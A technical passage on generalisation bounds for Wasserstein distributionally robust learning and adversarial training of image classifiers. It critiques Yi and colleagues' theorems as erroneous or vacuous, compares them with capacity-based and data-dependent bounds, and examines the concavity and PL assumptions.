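Theorem 1 concerns $W_\infty$. Suppose a model is input-robust on the training samples with radius $2r$ and tolerance $\epsilon$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Then with probability at least $1-\theta$, for every $r_0\le r$,

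$$\mathcal{E}(\infty,r_0)\le\epsilon+M\sqrt{\frac{(2d_0)^{\frac{2D}{r^2}+1}\log2+2\log(1/\theta)}{n}}.$$

Theorem 2 concerns $W_2$ and requires robustness with the larger radius $2r/\epsilon$ in the $\ell_2$ norm. Then, again with probability at least $1-\theta$,

$$\mathcal{E}(2,r_0)\le(M+1)\epsilon+M\sqrt{\frac{(2d_0)^{\frac{2\epsilon^2D}{r^2}+1}\log2+2\log(1/\theta)}{n}}.$$

The term with $\epsilon$ comes from changes in the loss around the training images. The square root is the sampling term, and it falls as $n$ grows.

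In Theorem 2, a smaller tolerance $\epsilon$ requires a larger radius. With $\epsilon=0.01$, the model must be robust to changes 200 times the size of the shift. Yi and colleagues note that $\epsilon$ cannot go to zero, because the required neighbourhoods would eventually cover all the data and the loss would have to be almost constant.

### Sorting images into cells

The method of proof comes from Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, who studied new data without any shift. They divide the space of labeled examples into $K$ cells before seeing the data. A learning algorithm is $(K,\epsilon)$-robust if a training example and any other example in the same cell always have losses within $\epsilon$ of each other. For instance, a classifier that keeps every training image at least $\gamma$ away from its decision boundary satisfies this with $\epsilon=0$ under the 0-or-1 loss,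 if each cell is narrower than $\gamma$ and contains only one label. Xu and Mannor prove that the generalisation gap of a robust algorithm is at most

$$\epsilon+M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln2+2\ln(1/\theta)}{n}}.$$

Yi and colleagues extend the argument to shifted data. They divide the inputs into $N$ cells $C_1,\dots,C_N$, where two inputs in the same cell differ by at most $r$ at every pixel value. Let $n_j$ be the number of training images in $C_j$, and let $g(x)$ be the highest loss within $\ell_\infty$ distance $r_0$ of $x$. The worst-case risk under $W_\infty$ is the average of $g$ over $P_0$. If $g_j$ is the average of $g$ over the images from $P_0$ that fall in $C_j$, the worst-case risk equals $\sum_jP_0(C_j)\,g_j$. Replacing each unknown probability $P_0(C_j)$ with the observed share $n_j/n$ gives

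$$\Big|\sum_jP_0(C_j)\,g_j-R_{P_n}(w)\Big|\le\Big|\sum_j\frac{n_j}{n}\,g_j-R_{P_n}(w)\Big|+\sum_j\Big|P_0(C_j)-\frac{n_j}{n}\Big|\,g_j.$$

Robustness bounds the first part on the right. If a training image $x_i$ is in $C_j$, every other image in the cell lies within $r$ of $x_i$, and the worst perturbation of that other image moves it by at most $r_0\le r$. The loss that enters $g_j$ is therefore the loss at some point within $2r$ of $x_i$, which is why the theorem assumes robustness at radius $2r$. So $g_j$ differs from the loss at $x_i$ by at most the largest change in loss within $2r$ of $x_i$, and by the robustness assumption, the average of these largest changes over the training images is at most $\epsilon$.

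The other part is at most $M\sum_j|P_0(C_j)-n_j/n|$, because no loss exceeds $M$. The counts $n_j$ behave like the results of $n$ rolls of a die with $N$ unequal faces. By the Bretagnolle–Huber–Carol inequality, the sum is at least $\lambda$ with probability at most $2^Ne^{-n\lambda^2/2}$. The factor $2^N$ is there because the sum is large only if some group of cells received too many images, and there are $2^N$ groups. Setting the probability equal to $\theta$ and solving for $\lambda$ gives

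$$\lambda=\sqrt{\frac{2N\ln2+2\ln(1/\theta)}{n}}.$$

This inequality involves only the counts, so the result holds for all models at once, including one trained on the same $n$ images.

Yi and colleagues write $N\log2$ where their inequality gives $2N\log2$. They also build the cells from balls of radius $r$, which can be $2r$ wide, although the proof needs cells at most $r$ wide. Xu and Mannor avoid this by using balls of half the radius. Yi and colleagues also use the mean displacement to bound $W_\infty$. Changing the constants fixes all three slips. Their version improves on Xu and Mannor's by limiting only the average change in loss around the training examples, which is all the proof needs, instead of the change around every example.

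### Under $W_2$, a few images can move far

For $W_2$ the proof adds a step that separates images that move a short way from images that move far. Let $P$ be any distribution within $W_2$ distance $r$ of $P_0$, and let $\pi$ be the cheapest transport plan, pairing inputs $x$ from $P_0$ with inputs $z$ from $P$. For any distance $s$,

$$R_P(w)\le\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le s}f(w,x+\delta)\Big]+M\,\pi\big(\|z-x\|_2>s\big).$$

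If an image moves at most $s$, its new loss is no higher than the worst loss within $s$. If it moves further, its loss is at most $M$. Markov's inequality limits how much mass can move further than $s$:

$$\pi\big(\|z-x\|_2>s\big)\le\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi\|z-x\|_2^2}{s^2}\le\frac{r^2}{s^2}.$$

Yi and colleagues choose $s=r/\epsilon$. In their version of the step, they set the mean squared displacement equal to $W_2$ instead of $W_2^2$ and do not square $s$. They conclude that at most a share $\epsilon$ of the mass moves further than $r/\epsilon$. This is true for $\epsilon\le1$ but weaker than necessary, since the correct calculation gives an upper bound of $\epsilon^2$.

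The better inequality allows a better theorem. Choose the share $q$ of the mass that may move far, and require robustness with radius $2r/\sqrt q$ and tolerance $\epsilon$. The cells may then be up to $r/\sqrt q$ wide in the $\ell_2$ norm, and if $N$ is the number of cells,

$$\mathcal{E}(2,r_0)\le\epsilon+Mq+M\sqrt{\frac{2N\ln2+2\ln(1/\theta)}{n}}.$$

With $q=\epsilon=0.01$, the model must be robust to changes of $20r$ instead of $200r$. A model robust to $\ell_2$ changes of up to $2/12$, the limit Yi and colleagues use in training, would be covered for $W_2$ shifts up to about 0.0083 instead of 0.00083. This proof also doesn't need the false lemma about maps that send each input to a single destination.

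Another inequality in the proof is false. Yi and colleagues claim that the average loss under the worst perturbations of size $r/\epsilon$ is never higher than the worst-case risk over the $W_2$ ball of radius $r$. Suppose $\epsilon=0.1$ and a classifier labels every image correctly, but each image is $5r$ from the decision boundary. The worst perturbations of size $r/\epsilon=10r$ cause every image to be misclassified, so the average error is 100%. In the $W_2$ ball, the mean squared displacement can be at most $r^2$, and moving an image to the boundary requires a squared displacement of $25r^2$, so at most 4% of the images can be misclassified.

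They use the false inequality to show that the training loss cannot be much higher than the worst-case risk. A simpler proof does not need it. Because $P_0$ is in the ball, the worst-case risk is at least $R_{P_0}(w)$, and the cell argument without any shift shows that $R_{P_n}(w)$ exceeds $R_{P_0}(w)$ by at most $\epsilon$ plus the sampling term.

### How many cells do photographs need?

The printed number of cells, $(2d_0)^{2D/r^2+1}$, is a more serious error because it depends on the unit of brightness. For CIFAR10, $d_0=3072$. Suppose cells are $4/255$ of the brightness range wide and images can use the whole range. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, then $D=3072$ and the formula gives about $10^{95{,}000{,}000}$ cells. If the same images and cells are measured on a scale from 0 to 255, it gives about $10^{371{,}000}$.

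Yi and colleagues cite a lemma about covering a polytope, a shape with flat sides, with balls. A short sampling argument gives the correct form. All the images lie in a polytope with $2d_0$ corners and an $\ell_2$ diameter of at most $2D$, and every point of the polytope is a weighted average of the corners. If we draw $k$ corners at random according to these weights, the root-mean-square distance between their plain average and the point is at most $2D/\sqrt{2k}$. At least one choice of $k$ corners must therefore have an average that close. There are at most $(2d_0)^k$ such averages, and balls of radius $r$ around them cover the polytope once $k\ge2D^2/r^2$. Hence

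$$N\le(2d_0)^{\frac{2D^2}{r^2}+1}.$$

This is the printed formula with $D$ squared, so it no longer depends on the unit. For CIFAR10, it gives about 10 to the power 290 billion.

A plain grid needs far fewer cells. If we divide the range of each pixel value into 64 equal intervals, each cell is slightly narrower than $4/255$ and the grid has $64^{3072}\approx10^{5549}$ cells. The table shows the sampling term for such grids, with the corrected factor of 2, $n=50{,}000$ training images and $\theta=0.05$.

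| Values per input | Cells | Sampling term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | $0.044M$ |
| 2 | 4,096 | $0.34M$ |
| 3 | 262,144 | $2.7M$ |
| 3,072 | about $10^{5549}$ | about $10^{2772}M$ |

The OOD generalisation error cannot exceed $M$, so the bound is vacuous for inputs with three or more values, which includes any image used in practice.

A different partition of the whole range of images would not help. Two different images whose values are all 0 or 1 differ by 1 in at least one value, so they cannot share a cell narrower than 1. Covering these images therefore takes at least $2^{3072}\approx10^{925}$ such cells, while the sampling term already exceeds $M$ at about 36,000. Yi and colleagues warn that their bounds become vacuous when $r$ is large. If images can use the whole range, the bounds are vacuous at every $r$ below 1. At $r=1$, a single cell contains every image, and the model must be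 robust to any change.

Real photographs occupy only a small part of this space, and the partition needs to cover only that part. But the part would have to be extremely small to keep the sampling term low. If 4,096 cells were enough for all the photographs that $P_0$ can produce, the sampling term would be $0.34M$. That many cells might be enough if photographs varied in only two ways, but they vary in at least three: lighting, position and pose.

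Yi and colleagues also argue from the formulas that a more input-robust model performs better on OOD data, and that more training samples can compensate for high dimension. But lowering $\epsilon$ from 0.2 to 0.1 makes no practical difference to a bound of $10^{2772}M$, and with the grid above, compensating for the dimension would take more than $10^{5549}$ images.

### A model that is right only near its training images

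No proof that uses only the training loss and the robustness around the training images can avoid this problem. Suppose every image should get the label "cat" and the pixel values are spread evenly and independently over the range from 0 to 1. Consider a model with zero loss within $2r$ of each training image, where $r=4/255$, and a loss that rises to $M$ just outside. Its training loss is zero, and it is perfectly input-robust on the training samples. A new image is within $2r$ of a given training image only if all 3072 values match to within $8/255$, which happens with probability at most $(16/255)^{3072}\approx10^{-3694}$. The model's risk on new images is therefore practically $M$, even without a shift.

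The example also shows that Theorem 1 is false as printed. If pixel values run from 0 to ten billion, the printed formula gives only about 6,300 cells and a bound of $\epsilon+0.30M$, but the true value for this model is almost $M$. Using the corrected number of cells removes the contradiction because it raises the bound far above $M$.

Yi and colleagues present it as an advantage that their bounds are "independent of the model capacity". Capacity is how many different functions a class of models can represent. Unlike bounds based on capacity, theirs do not grow with the number of parameters. But they must hold for every conceivable model, including one that is right only near its training images, which is why they depend so strongly on the dimension of the data. A bound based on capacity can exclude such models when the class is too simple to represent them.

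### Bounds that depend on capacity

Lee and Raginsky (2017), in *Minimax statistical learning with Wasserstein distances*, choose the model with the lowest worst-case risk over a Wasserstein ball around $P_n$. They then bound its worst-case risk over the ball of the same radius around $P_0$. Their measure of capacity is the entropy integral

$$\mathfrak{C}=\int_0^\infty\sqrt{\log\mathcal{N}(u)}\,du,$$

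where $\mathcal{N}(u)$ is the number of functions needed so that every loss function in the class is within $u$ of one of them at every input. If the slope of every loss function is at most $L$ and the set of examples has diameter $\Delta$, then with probability at least $1-\theta$ the worst-case risk of the chosen model exceeds the lowest in the class by at most

$$\frac{48\,\mathfrak{C}}{\sqrt n}+\frac{48L\Delta^p}{\sqrt n\,r^{p-1}}+3M\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\theta)}{2n}}.$$

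Under $W_2$, the middle term grows without limit as $r$ goes to zero, even though the problem at $r=0$ is ordinary learning. Lee and Raginsky acknowledge that their bound does not recover the ordinary rate for $p>1$. *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2018) criticises an earlier form of the bound for the same behaviour and derives a replacement.

Lee and Raginsky work out all the constants for a one-neuron network under $W_1$, so we can compute the bound for CIFAR10. The neuron applies a bounded function to a weighted sum of the pixel values. Suppose this function is the hyperbolic tangent, the weights have an $\ell_2$ norm of at most 1, the labels are $-1$ and $1$ for two groups of classes, and the loss is the squared error, which is then at most 4. With 50,000 images and pixel values from 0 to 1, the bound is about 4,200. Reducing it to 4 would take about 56 billion images.

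Sinha and colleagues bound the worst-case risk by the penalised training loss from the dual formula plus an error term. For a model with $k$ parameters the error term is

$$b_1\sqrt{\frac{kA}{n}}+b_2A\sqrt{\frac tn},$$

and the bound holds with probability at least $1-e^{-t}$. Here $b_1$ and $b_2$ are fixed but unspecified numbers, and $A$ combines the range of the parameters, how fast the loss changes with them, and the largest loss of one reference model. Even if $b_1$ and $A$ were both 1, a network with ten million parameters and 50,000 training images would have an error term of at least 14, when the loss is at most 1.

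These capacity-based bounds are also vacuous, but by a far smaller margin. The one-neuron bound is about 1,000 times the largest loss and grows roughly in proportion to the number of pixel values, whereas the bound with cells grows eightfold with each additional pixel value. Sinha and colleagues concede that their bounds may be too large for security-critical applications. Their plot omits the error term when comparing the certificate with measured worst-case losses, so the close agreement is not evidence that the full bound is tight.

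### Counting only the occupied cells

Most of the $10^{5549}$ cells contain no training image. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, use this to improve the result of Xu and Mannor, who had left open whether the factor $\sqrt K$ could be reduced. Agrawal and Jia claimed a reduction in 2017 and later acknowledged that Qian and colleagues had refuted it. Qian and colleagues also proved that $\sqrt K$ is unavoidable for the worst distribution. Kawaguchi and colleagues avoid the worst case by letting the bound depend on the data. If $T$ is the number of occupied cells and $\zeta$ the largest loss of the trained model at any input, their sampling term is

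$$\zeta\left((\sqrt2+1)\sqrt{\frac{T\ln(2K/\theta)}{n}}+\frac{2T\ln(2K/\theta)}{n}\right).$$

The bound now depends on the total number of cells only through its logarithm. The original bound used the largest loss of any model in the class, so replacing that loss with $\zeta$ can also tighten the bound. Kawaguchi and colleagues show that if the cell probabilities, sorted from largest to smallest, fall off exponentially or in a similar way, $T$ grows only like a power of $\ln n$, however many cells there are.

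Despite this large improvement, the bound is still vacuous for CIFAR10. With $K=10^{5549}$, the logarithm is about 12,800. If all 50,000 training images fell in a single cell, the sampling term would be about $1.7\zeta$. But two images share a cell only if they differ by less than $4/255$ at all 3072 values, so nearly every image probably has its own cell. The term is then about $26{,}000\,\zeta$, and more images would not lower it until they began to share cells.

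A sharper inequality for the counts cannot make the bound useful with cells this small. If almost every new image falls in a cell without a training image, the total error in the observed shares $n_j/n$, $\sum_j|P_0(C_j)-n_j/n|$, is itself close to 2. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) points out that Kawaguchi and colleagues also leave the robustness term $\epsilon$ unchanged. Even with very few cells, the bound would be useful only for a model whose loss changes little across each cell.

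### Concave certificates

*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) bounds the worst-case risk without assuming that the loss has a bounded slope. Let $h(t)$ be the largest increase in loss that moving any single training input by at most $t$ can cause. Under $W_1$, the certificate is the lowest concave curve on or above $h$. Its height at $r$ is an upper limit on how much a shift of size $r$ from $P_n$ can raise the risk. The curve has to be concave because a shift can move some inputs far and leave others in place. On a concave curve, the average height over unequal movements is never more than the height at the average movement. For other finite $p$, the same construction works with $t^p$ in place of $t$.

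For the four points at distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 from the decision boundary, moving the nearest point by 0.1 raises its loss from 0 to 1. So $h$ jumps to 1 at 0.1, and the lowest concave curve above $h$ rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 between 0 and 0.1. At a $W_1$ radius of 0.05, the certificate is therefore an error of 50%. The true worst case is 37.5%, reached by moving all of the nearest point's mass and half of the next point's mass across the boundary. Chu also gives a lower bound, which is 22.5% here and corresponds to letting each point's mass move by 0.05 on average.

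The certificate can therefore give a usable bound, but only for shifts measured from the training images. It covers $P_0$ only if the ball around $P_n$ is large enough to contain $P_0$. Chu says the necessary radius is of the order of $n^{-1/d_0}$, which for CIFAR10 is $50{,}000^{-1/3072}\approx0.996$, ignoring the constant factor. Halving this radius would take $2^{3072}$ times as many images. Chu acknowledges that this rate is worse than the usual $1/\sqrt n$, and presents the approach as useful for certain networks with very many parameters.

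### Measuring robustness on held-out images

Test images remove the need for both cells and capacity, provided that nobody used them to train or choose the model. For a fixed model, $g(x)$ is an ordinary quantity between 0 and $M$, and its average over $P_0$ is the worst-case risk under $W_\infty$. Hoeffding's inequality for averages of independent bounded quantities then gives, for $m$ test images $x'_1,\dots,x'_m$ and with probability at least $1-\theta$,

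$$\sup_{P:\,W_\infty(P_0,P)\le r_0}R_P(w)\le\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^mg(x'_i)+M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\theta)}{2m}}.$$

For the 10,000 test images of CIFAR10 and $\theta=0.05$, the last term is about $0.012M$. It does not depend on the number of pixels or parameters.

Under $W_2$ the dual formula does the same job. For any penalty $\gamma$ chosen before looking at the test images,

$$\sup_{P:\,W_2(P_0,P)\le r}R_P(w)\le\gamma r^2+\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\sup_z\big\{f(w,z)-\gamma\|z-x'_i\|_2^2\big\}+M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\theta)}{2m}}.$$

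Sinha and colleagues propose computing the first two terms on test data to get a guarantee for shifts away from the test set. Adding the third term extends the guarantee to shifts away from $P_0$.

The highest loss around each test image is hard to find. An attack such as PGD gives only a lower limit on it, while the bound needs an upper limit. In Sinha and colleagues' formula, if the loss is smooth, a large enough $\gamma$ makes the inner problem strongly concave, so gradient ascent finds the maximum. In their experiment on handwritten digits, this held for 98% of the training images at the chosen $\gamma$. A large $\gamma$ gives a tight bound only for small shifts, and the method loses its guarantee for large shifts.

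For example, the $W_\infty$ attacks of Le and colleagues raised their ResNet-18's error on the CIFAR10 test images to 44.46%. If someone could prove that no worse perturbations exist, the worst-case error around $P_0$ would be at most about 45.7%, with 95% confidence.

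## Can adversarial training achieve the robustness that the bounds require?

The theorems of Yi and colleagues apply to any model that is input-robust on its training samples, however it was trained. To show that adversarial training produces such models, they analyse one algorithm and prove that it brings the loss on perturbed training images close to the lowest achievable value. The proof assumes that the loss curves downwards as the input changes, but cross-entropy in an ordinary network mostly curves upwards. The result is also of little use if the lowest value is high.

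### The algorithm

The adversarial loss of a model is its average loss on the training images after the worst permitted perturbation of each:

$$\tilde R(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le s}f(w,x_i+\delta).$$

To match their theorems, Yi and colleagues set the radius $s$ to $2r$ for a model that should withstand $W_\infty$ shifts of size $r$, and to $2r/\epsilon_0$ for $W_2$ shifts of that size, where $\epsilon_0$ is a small constant. Training with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of $2/255$ would cover $W_\infty$ shifts of up to $1/255$. With $\epsilon_0=0.1$, training with an $\ell_2$ limit of $2/12$ would cover $W_2$ shifts of up to about 0.0083.

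The algorithm runs for $T$ training steps. Step $t$ has three parts:

1. Pick one training image $x_i$ at random.
2. Starting from an initial perturbation $\delta_1$, repeat $K$ times: $\delta_{k+1}=\Pi\big(\delta_k+\eta_x\nabla_xf(w_t,x_i+\delta_k)\big)$. The projection $\Pi$ works as in PGD.
3. Update the parameters on the perturbed image: $w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta_t\nabla_wf(w_t,x_i+\delta_{K+1})$.

The update in part 3 treats the perturbation as fixed, although the worst perturbation changes with $w$. If the perturbation attains the exact maximum and that maximum is unique, the gradient of the maximum loss equals the gradient of the loss with the perturbation held fixed, so the update is still correct. The $K$ inner steps therefore have to come close enough to that maximum.

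### How fast the adversarial loss falls

Theorem 3 of Yi and colleagues gives the rate. It assumes that the gradient with respect to $w$ never has a norm above $G$, and that the gradients change at limited rates: $L_{11}$ and $L_{12}$ limit how fast the gradient in $w$ changes with $w$ and with the input, and $L_{21}$ and $L_{22}$ do the same for the gradient in the input. It also assumes that the loss is strongly concave in the perturbation, with curvature of at most $-\mu_x$ in every direction, and that $\tilde R$ satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition with a constant $\mu_w$:

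$$\tfrac12\|\nabla\tilde R(w)\|^2\ge\mu_w\big(\tilde R(w)-\min\tilde R\big).$$

With step sizes $\eta_x=1/L_{22}$ and $\eta_t=1/(\mu_wt)$, and with

$$K\ge\frac{L_{22}}{\mu_x}\log\frac{8T\mu_wd_0s^2}{GL},\qquad L=L_{11}+\frac{L_{12}L_{21}}{\mu_x},$$

the expected adversarial loss after $T$ steps exceeds the lowest achievable value by at most

$$\frac{G^2L}{\mu_w^2\,T}.$$

Because the inner objective is strongly concave, each inner step multiplies the squared distance to the worst perturbation by at most $1-\mu_x/L_{22}$. If that factor is 0.9, fifty steps reduce the squared distance to about 0.5% of its starting value. The proof omits a square root and the factor $L_{12}$ when it converts this squared distance into an error in the gradient. Correcting both omissions changes only the number of inner steps required.

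The PL condition takes care of the outer steps. Let $a_t$ be the expected gap between the adversarial loss and its minimum before step $t$. Yi and colleagues show that

$$a_{t+1}\le\Big(1-\frac2t\Big)a_t+\frac{G^2L}{\mu_w^2t^2}.$$

The PL condition produces the factor $1-2/t$, and the added term limits the error from taking steps of finite size on one image at a time. The factor is zero at $t=2$, so the bound no longer depends on the starting point, and from then on the gap is at most $G^2L/(\mu_w^2t)$. Yi and colleagues also prove a version that holds with probability at least $1-\theta$ and has an extra factor that grows very slowly with $T$. This factor is $\log((\log T)/\theta)$ in their proof, but the theorem is printed with the smaller $\log\log(T/\theta)$.

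### From a low adversarial loss to a bound on shifted data

A low adversarial loss implies input-robustness. Yi and colleagues prove in Proposition 1 that if $\tilde R(w)\le\epsilon$, then the ordinary training loss is at most $\epsilon$ and the model is input-robust with radius $s$ and tolerance $2\epsilon$. They get $2\epsilon$ by bounding the average rise in loss and the average fall in loss by $\epsilon$ each, then adding the two bounds. The tolerance can be lowered to $\epsilon$ because losses are never negative. For example, if an image has a loss of 0.1 and its permitted perturbations give losses between 0.02 and 0.3, then no perturbation can change the loss by more than the largest value, 0.3. Averaging this bound over all images gives a tolerance of $\epsilon$.

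Corollary 1 combines the results. Suppose the lowest achievable adversarial loss is at most $\epsilon_0$. Let $a$ be the remaining gap after training and $S$ the sampling term from the theorem for the relevant Wasserstein distance. The worst-case risk is then at most

$$3\epsilon_0+3a+S\quad\text{under }W_\infty,\qquad(2M+3)(\epsilon_0+a)+S\quad\text{under }W_2.$$

Under $W_\infty$, the training loss contributes $\epsilon_0+a$ to the bound and the robustness term contributes $2(\epsilon_0+a)$, which gives the factor of 3. This factor can be reduced to 1 with the argument that uses cells, which bounds the worst-case risk by $\tilde R(w)+S$ because it needs only the highest loss within $2r$ of each training image.

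The $W_2$ part of the corollary contains a larger error. Yi and colleagues state it for a ball of radius $r/\epsilon_0$, but their Theorem 2 supports only a radius of about $r$. Training keeps the loss low within $2r/\epsilon_0$ of each training image. In a $W_2$ ball of radius $r/\epsilon_0$, almost a quarter of the probability mass can move slightly further than $2r/\epsilon_0$, to points where the loss may be $M$. The worst-case risk could therefore be almost $M/4$, however small $\epsilon_0$ is and however many images the model trains on.

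Yi and colleagues summarise the corollary as showing that the excess risk on OOD data is at most of order $1/\sqrt n+1/T$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The first term comes from $S$ and the second from $a$. The summary leaves out $\epsilon_0$, which neither more data nor longer training reduces. Their "excess risk" is the whole worst-case risk, so the stated order would make it fall to zero. If the lowest achievable adversarial loss were 0.3, their $W_\infty$ bound would instead approach 0.9.

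Published results suggest that $\epsilon_0$ can matter. The CIFAR10 network of Mądry and colleagues misclassified about 54% of test images under attack. Every misclassified image has a cross-entropy of at least $\ln2$, so the network's average loss on the attacked test images was at least 0.37. The loss on attacked training images may be lower, but the theorem does not guarantee that it is close to zero.

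### Cross-entropy curves the wrong way

The ResNet34 networks that Yi and colleagues train use ReLUs, which pass on their input if it is positive and otherwise output zero. Such a network is therefore linear in a small region around almost every image, where each class's score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores, so within such a region it is also convex in the image and cannot be strongly concave.

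With two classes, the cross-entropy is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, where the margin $m$ is the score of the right class minus the score of the wrong one. Suppose an image has a margin of 2, and a perturbation lowers it by 1 while the opposite perturbation raises it by 1. The loss is 0.127 at the image, 0.313 after the first perturbation and 0.049 after the second. The average of the two perturbed losses is 0.181, whereas strong concavity would require it to be below the loss at the image.

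Yi and colleagues call their assumption reasonable for small perturbations, but the curvature at an image doesn't depend on how far the image may move. The assumption also covers every setting of the parameters, including all weights being zero, where the loss is the same for every input and so has no curvature. The proof only needs strong concavity near the parameters that training passes through, but a ReLU network with cross-entropy fails this weaker condition too.

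Even for a smooth network, strong concavity conflicts with a low adversarial loss. Adding the concavity inequalities for $\delta$ and $-\delta$ cancels the gradient and leaves

$$\frac{f(w,x_i+\delta)+f(w,x_i-\delta)}2\le f(w,x_i)-\frac{\mu_x}2\|\delta\|_2^2.$$

The left side cannot be negative, so the loss at every training image is at least $\mu_xs^2/2$ under an $\ell_2$ limit of $s$. An adversarial loss of $\epsilon_0$ is therefore possible only if $\mu_x\le2\epsilon_0/s^2$. For $W_2$ shifts, where $s=2r/\epsilon_0$, this becomes $\mu_x\le\epsilon_0^3/(2r^2)$, so halving $\epsilon_0$ for the same shift cuts the largest possible $\mu_x$ to an eighth. The required number of inner steps is proportional to $L_{22}/\mu_x$, up to a logarithmic factor, and the constant $L$ in the convergence rate also grows as $\mu_x$ shrinks. The small adversarial loss needed for a useful bound is therefore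 harder to reach.

Adversarial training may still work in practice. In a linear region with two classes, the worst $\ell_\infty$ perturbation moves every pixel by the full amount in the direction that lowers the margin, and PGD finds it easily. With more classes, there can be several local maxima, for example one for each wrong label. The only evidence that these maxima have similar losses comes from the random restarts of Mądry and colleagues, not from Theorem 3.

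### What the PL condition requires

The PL condition allows a loss to be non-convex, but the gradient must stay large wherever the loss is above its minimum. A local minimum with a loss 0.2 above the lowest value violates it, because the gradient there is zero. Yi and colleagues justify the condition by citing work that found or proved that every point with zero gradient is a global minimum in networks with many more parameters than they need to fit the data. The PL condition is stronger, since it also rules out long, nearly flat slopes.

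Cross-entropy has such slopes. In a two-class model with a single weight $w$, where the margin after the worst perturbation is $w$, the loss $\ln(1+e^{-w})$ falls towards zero as $w$ grows but never reaches it. When the loss is 0.01, the slope is also about 0.01, so half the squared slope is about 0.00005 and $\mu_w$ can be at most 0.005. At a loss of 0.0001, $\mu_w$ can be at most 0.00005, and no positive constant works for all $w$. Even if training stopped at a loss of 0.01, the factor $1/\mu_w^2$ in the bound would be about 40,000. By contrast, the squared-error loss $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$ satisfies the condition with $\mu_w=1$, because half its squared slope equals the loss.

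### Adding a penalty to make the inner problem concave

Sinha and colleagues do not assume that the loss is concave. They subtract a penalty that curves downwards more strongly than the loss can curve upwards. For each image they maximise

$$\varphi_\gamma(w,x)=\max_z\big\{f(w,z)-\gamma\|z-x\|_2^2\big\},$$

which is the inner problem of the duality formula with a fixed price $\gamma$. If the gradient of the loss in the input changes at a rate of at most $L_{22}$, the loss has curvature of at most $L_{22}$ in any direction. The penalty subtracts $2\gamma$, so the whole expression is strongly concave when $\gamma>L_{22}/2$. Gradient ascent then finds its only peak. The loss must be smooth, so Sinha and colleagues replace ReLUs with exponential linear units, which have no kink.

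The two-class loss $\ln(1+e^{-m})$ has curvature of at most 0.25. If the margin $m$ is treated as a one-pixel image, $\gamma$ above 0.125 therefore guarantees that the loss minus the penalty has a single peak. With $\gamma=0.5$, maximizing this difference moves an image from $m=2$, where the loss is 0.127, to $m\approx1.866$, where the loss is 0.144. Moving further would add less to the loss than to the penalty. With $\gamma$ below 0.125, the difference can have two peaks for some images, and gradient ascent may stop at the lower one.

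Training then works as in ordinary adversarial training, but on the images that maximise the penalised loss. For a loss that is non-convex in the parameters, Sinha and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient falls at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$, down to a level set by the accuracy of the inner maximisation. This result is weaker than convergence to a global minimum, but it does not need the PL condition.

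Their certificate takes the duality formula and replaces the average over $P_0$ with one over the training images, plus the capacity-based error term already described. For any $\gamma\ge0$,

$$\sup_{P:\,W_2(P_0,P)\le r}R_P(w)\le\gamma r^2+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varphi_\gamma(w,x_i)+\text{error}.$$

Let $\hat z_i$ be the point to which image $x_i$ moves, and let $\hat r$ be the root-mean-square distance moved. At $r=\hat r$, the term $\gamma\hat r^2$ cancels the penalties inside $\varphi_\gamma$, so the certificate equals the average of $f(w,\hat z_i)$. This average is the worst-case risk within $\hat r$ of $P_n$, because the moved images form a distribution within that distance and the certificate is an upper bound. In the one-pixel example, the image moves by 0.134, and the certificate at that radius is 0.144, the loss at the image's new position. At other radii the certificate still holds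 but may be loose.

Sinha and colleagues also tested the method on a task where the environment changed after training. In a simulation, an agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole. An episode ends after 400 steps, or earlier if the pole falls too far or the cart strays too far. They trained a standard agent and a robust one, both with Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action in each state. When training the robust agent, they shifted each next state towards a nearby worse one, with a penalty for larger shifts. They then doubled the pole's mass, halved its length or made gravity five times as strong. The table gives the mean number of steps per episode over 1,000 trials.

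| Environment | Ordinary agent | Robust agent |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Heavier pole | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Shorter pole | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Stronger gravity | 189.8 | 398.5 |

These are large gains on shifts that neither agent encountered in training. However, the experiment used one simple task, and each agent stored its estimates in a table over a coarse grid of states, so it does not test the theory for smooth neural networks. Sinha and colleagues also did not compare the robust agent with other forms of adversarial training on this task.

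Yi and colleagues object that the method can be impractical because the penalty has to be large. The penalty does limit how far images can move. At the maximum of the inner problem, the distance moved equals the slope of the loss divided by $2\gamma$. For the two-class loss, the slope is at most 1 and $\gamma$ must exceed 0.125, so an image can move by up to 4. If the margin changes ten times as fast with the image, the slope is at most 10 but the curvature can reach 25, so $\gamma$ must exceed 12.5 and no image can move further than 0.4. In the handwritten-digit experiment, when $\gamma$ was halved, the inner problem was not strongly concave for more than 10% of the images.

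However, the objection is hard to reconcile with Theorem 3, in which Yi and colleagues assume that the loss is strongly concave without a penalty. Under that assumption, Sinha and colleagues could set $\gamma$ to zero. They need a large penalty only because the loss can curve upwards.

### Attacks that share a budget across images

Ordinary adversarial training gives every image the same limit, which matches $W_\infty$. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, study attacks under finite $p$. For a small radius $r$, they approximate the increase in worst-case loss by

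$$r\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_xf(w,x)\|_*^q\Big)^{1/q},\qquad\frac1p+\frac1q=1,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the norm dual to the ground metric. For the $\ell_2$ norm, the dual is again $\ell_2$. Suppose two images have gradients of length 1 and 3, and the radius is 0.1. Under $W_\infty$ both move by 0.1 and the average loss rises by about 0.2. Under $W_2$ the best attack moves them in proportion to their gradients, by about 0.045 and 0.134, and the loss rises by about 0.224.

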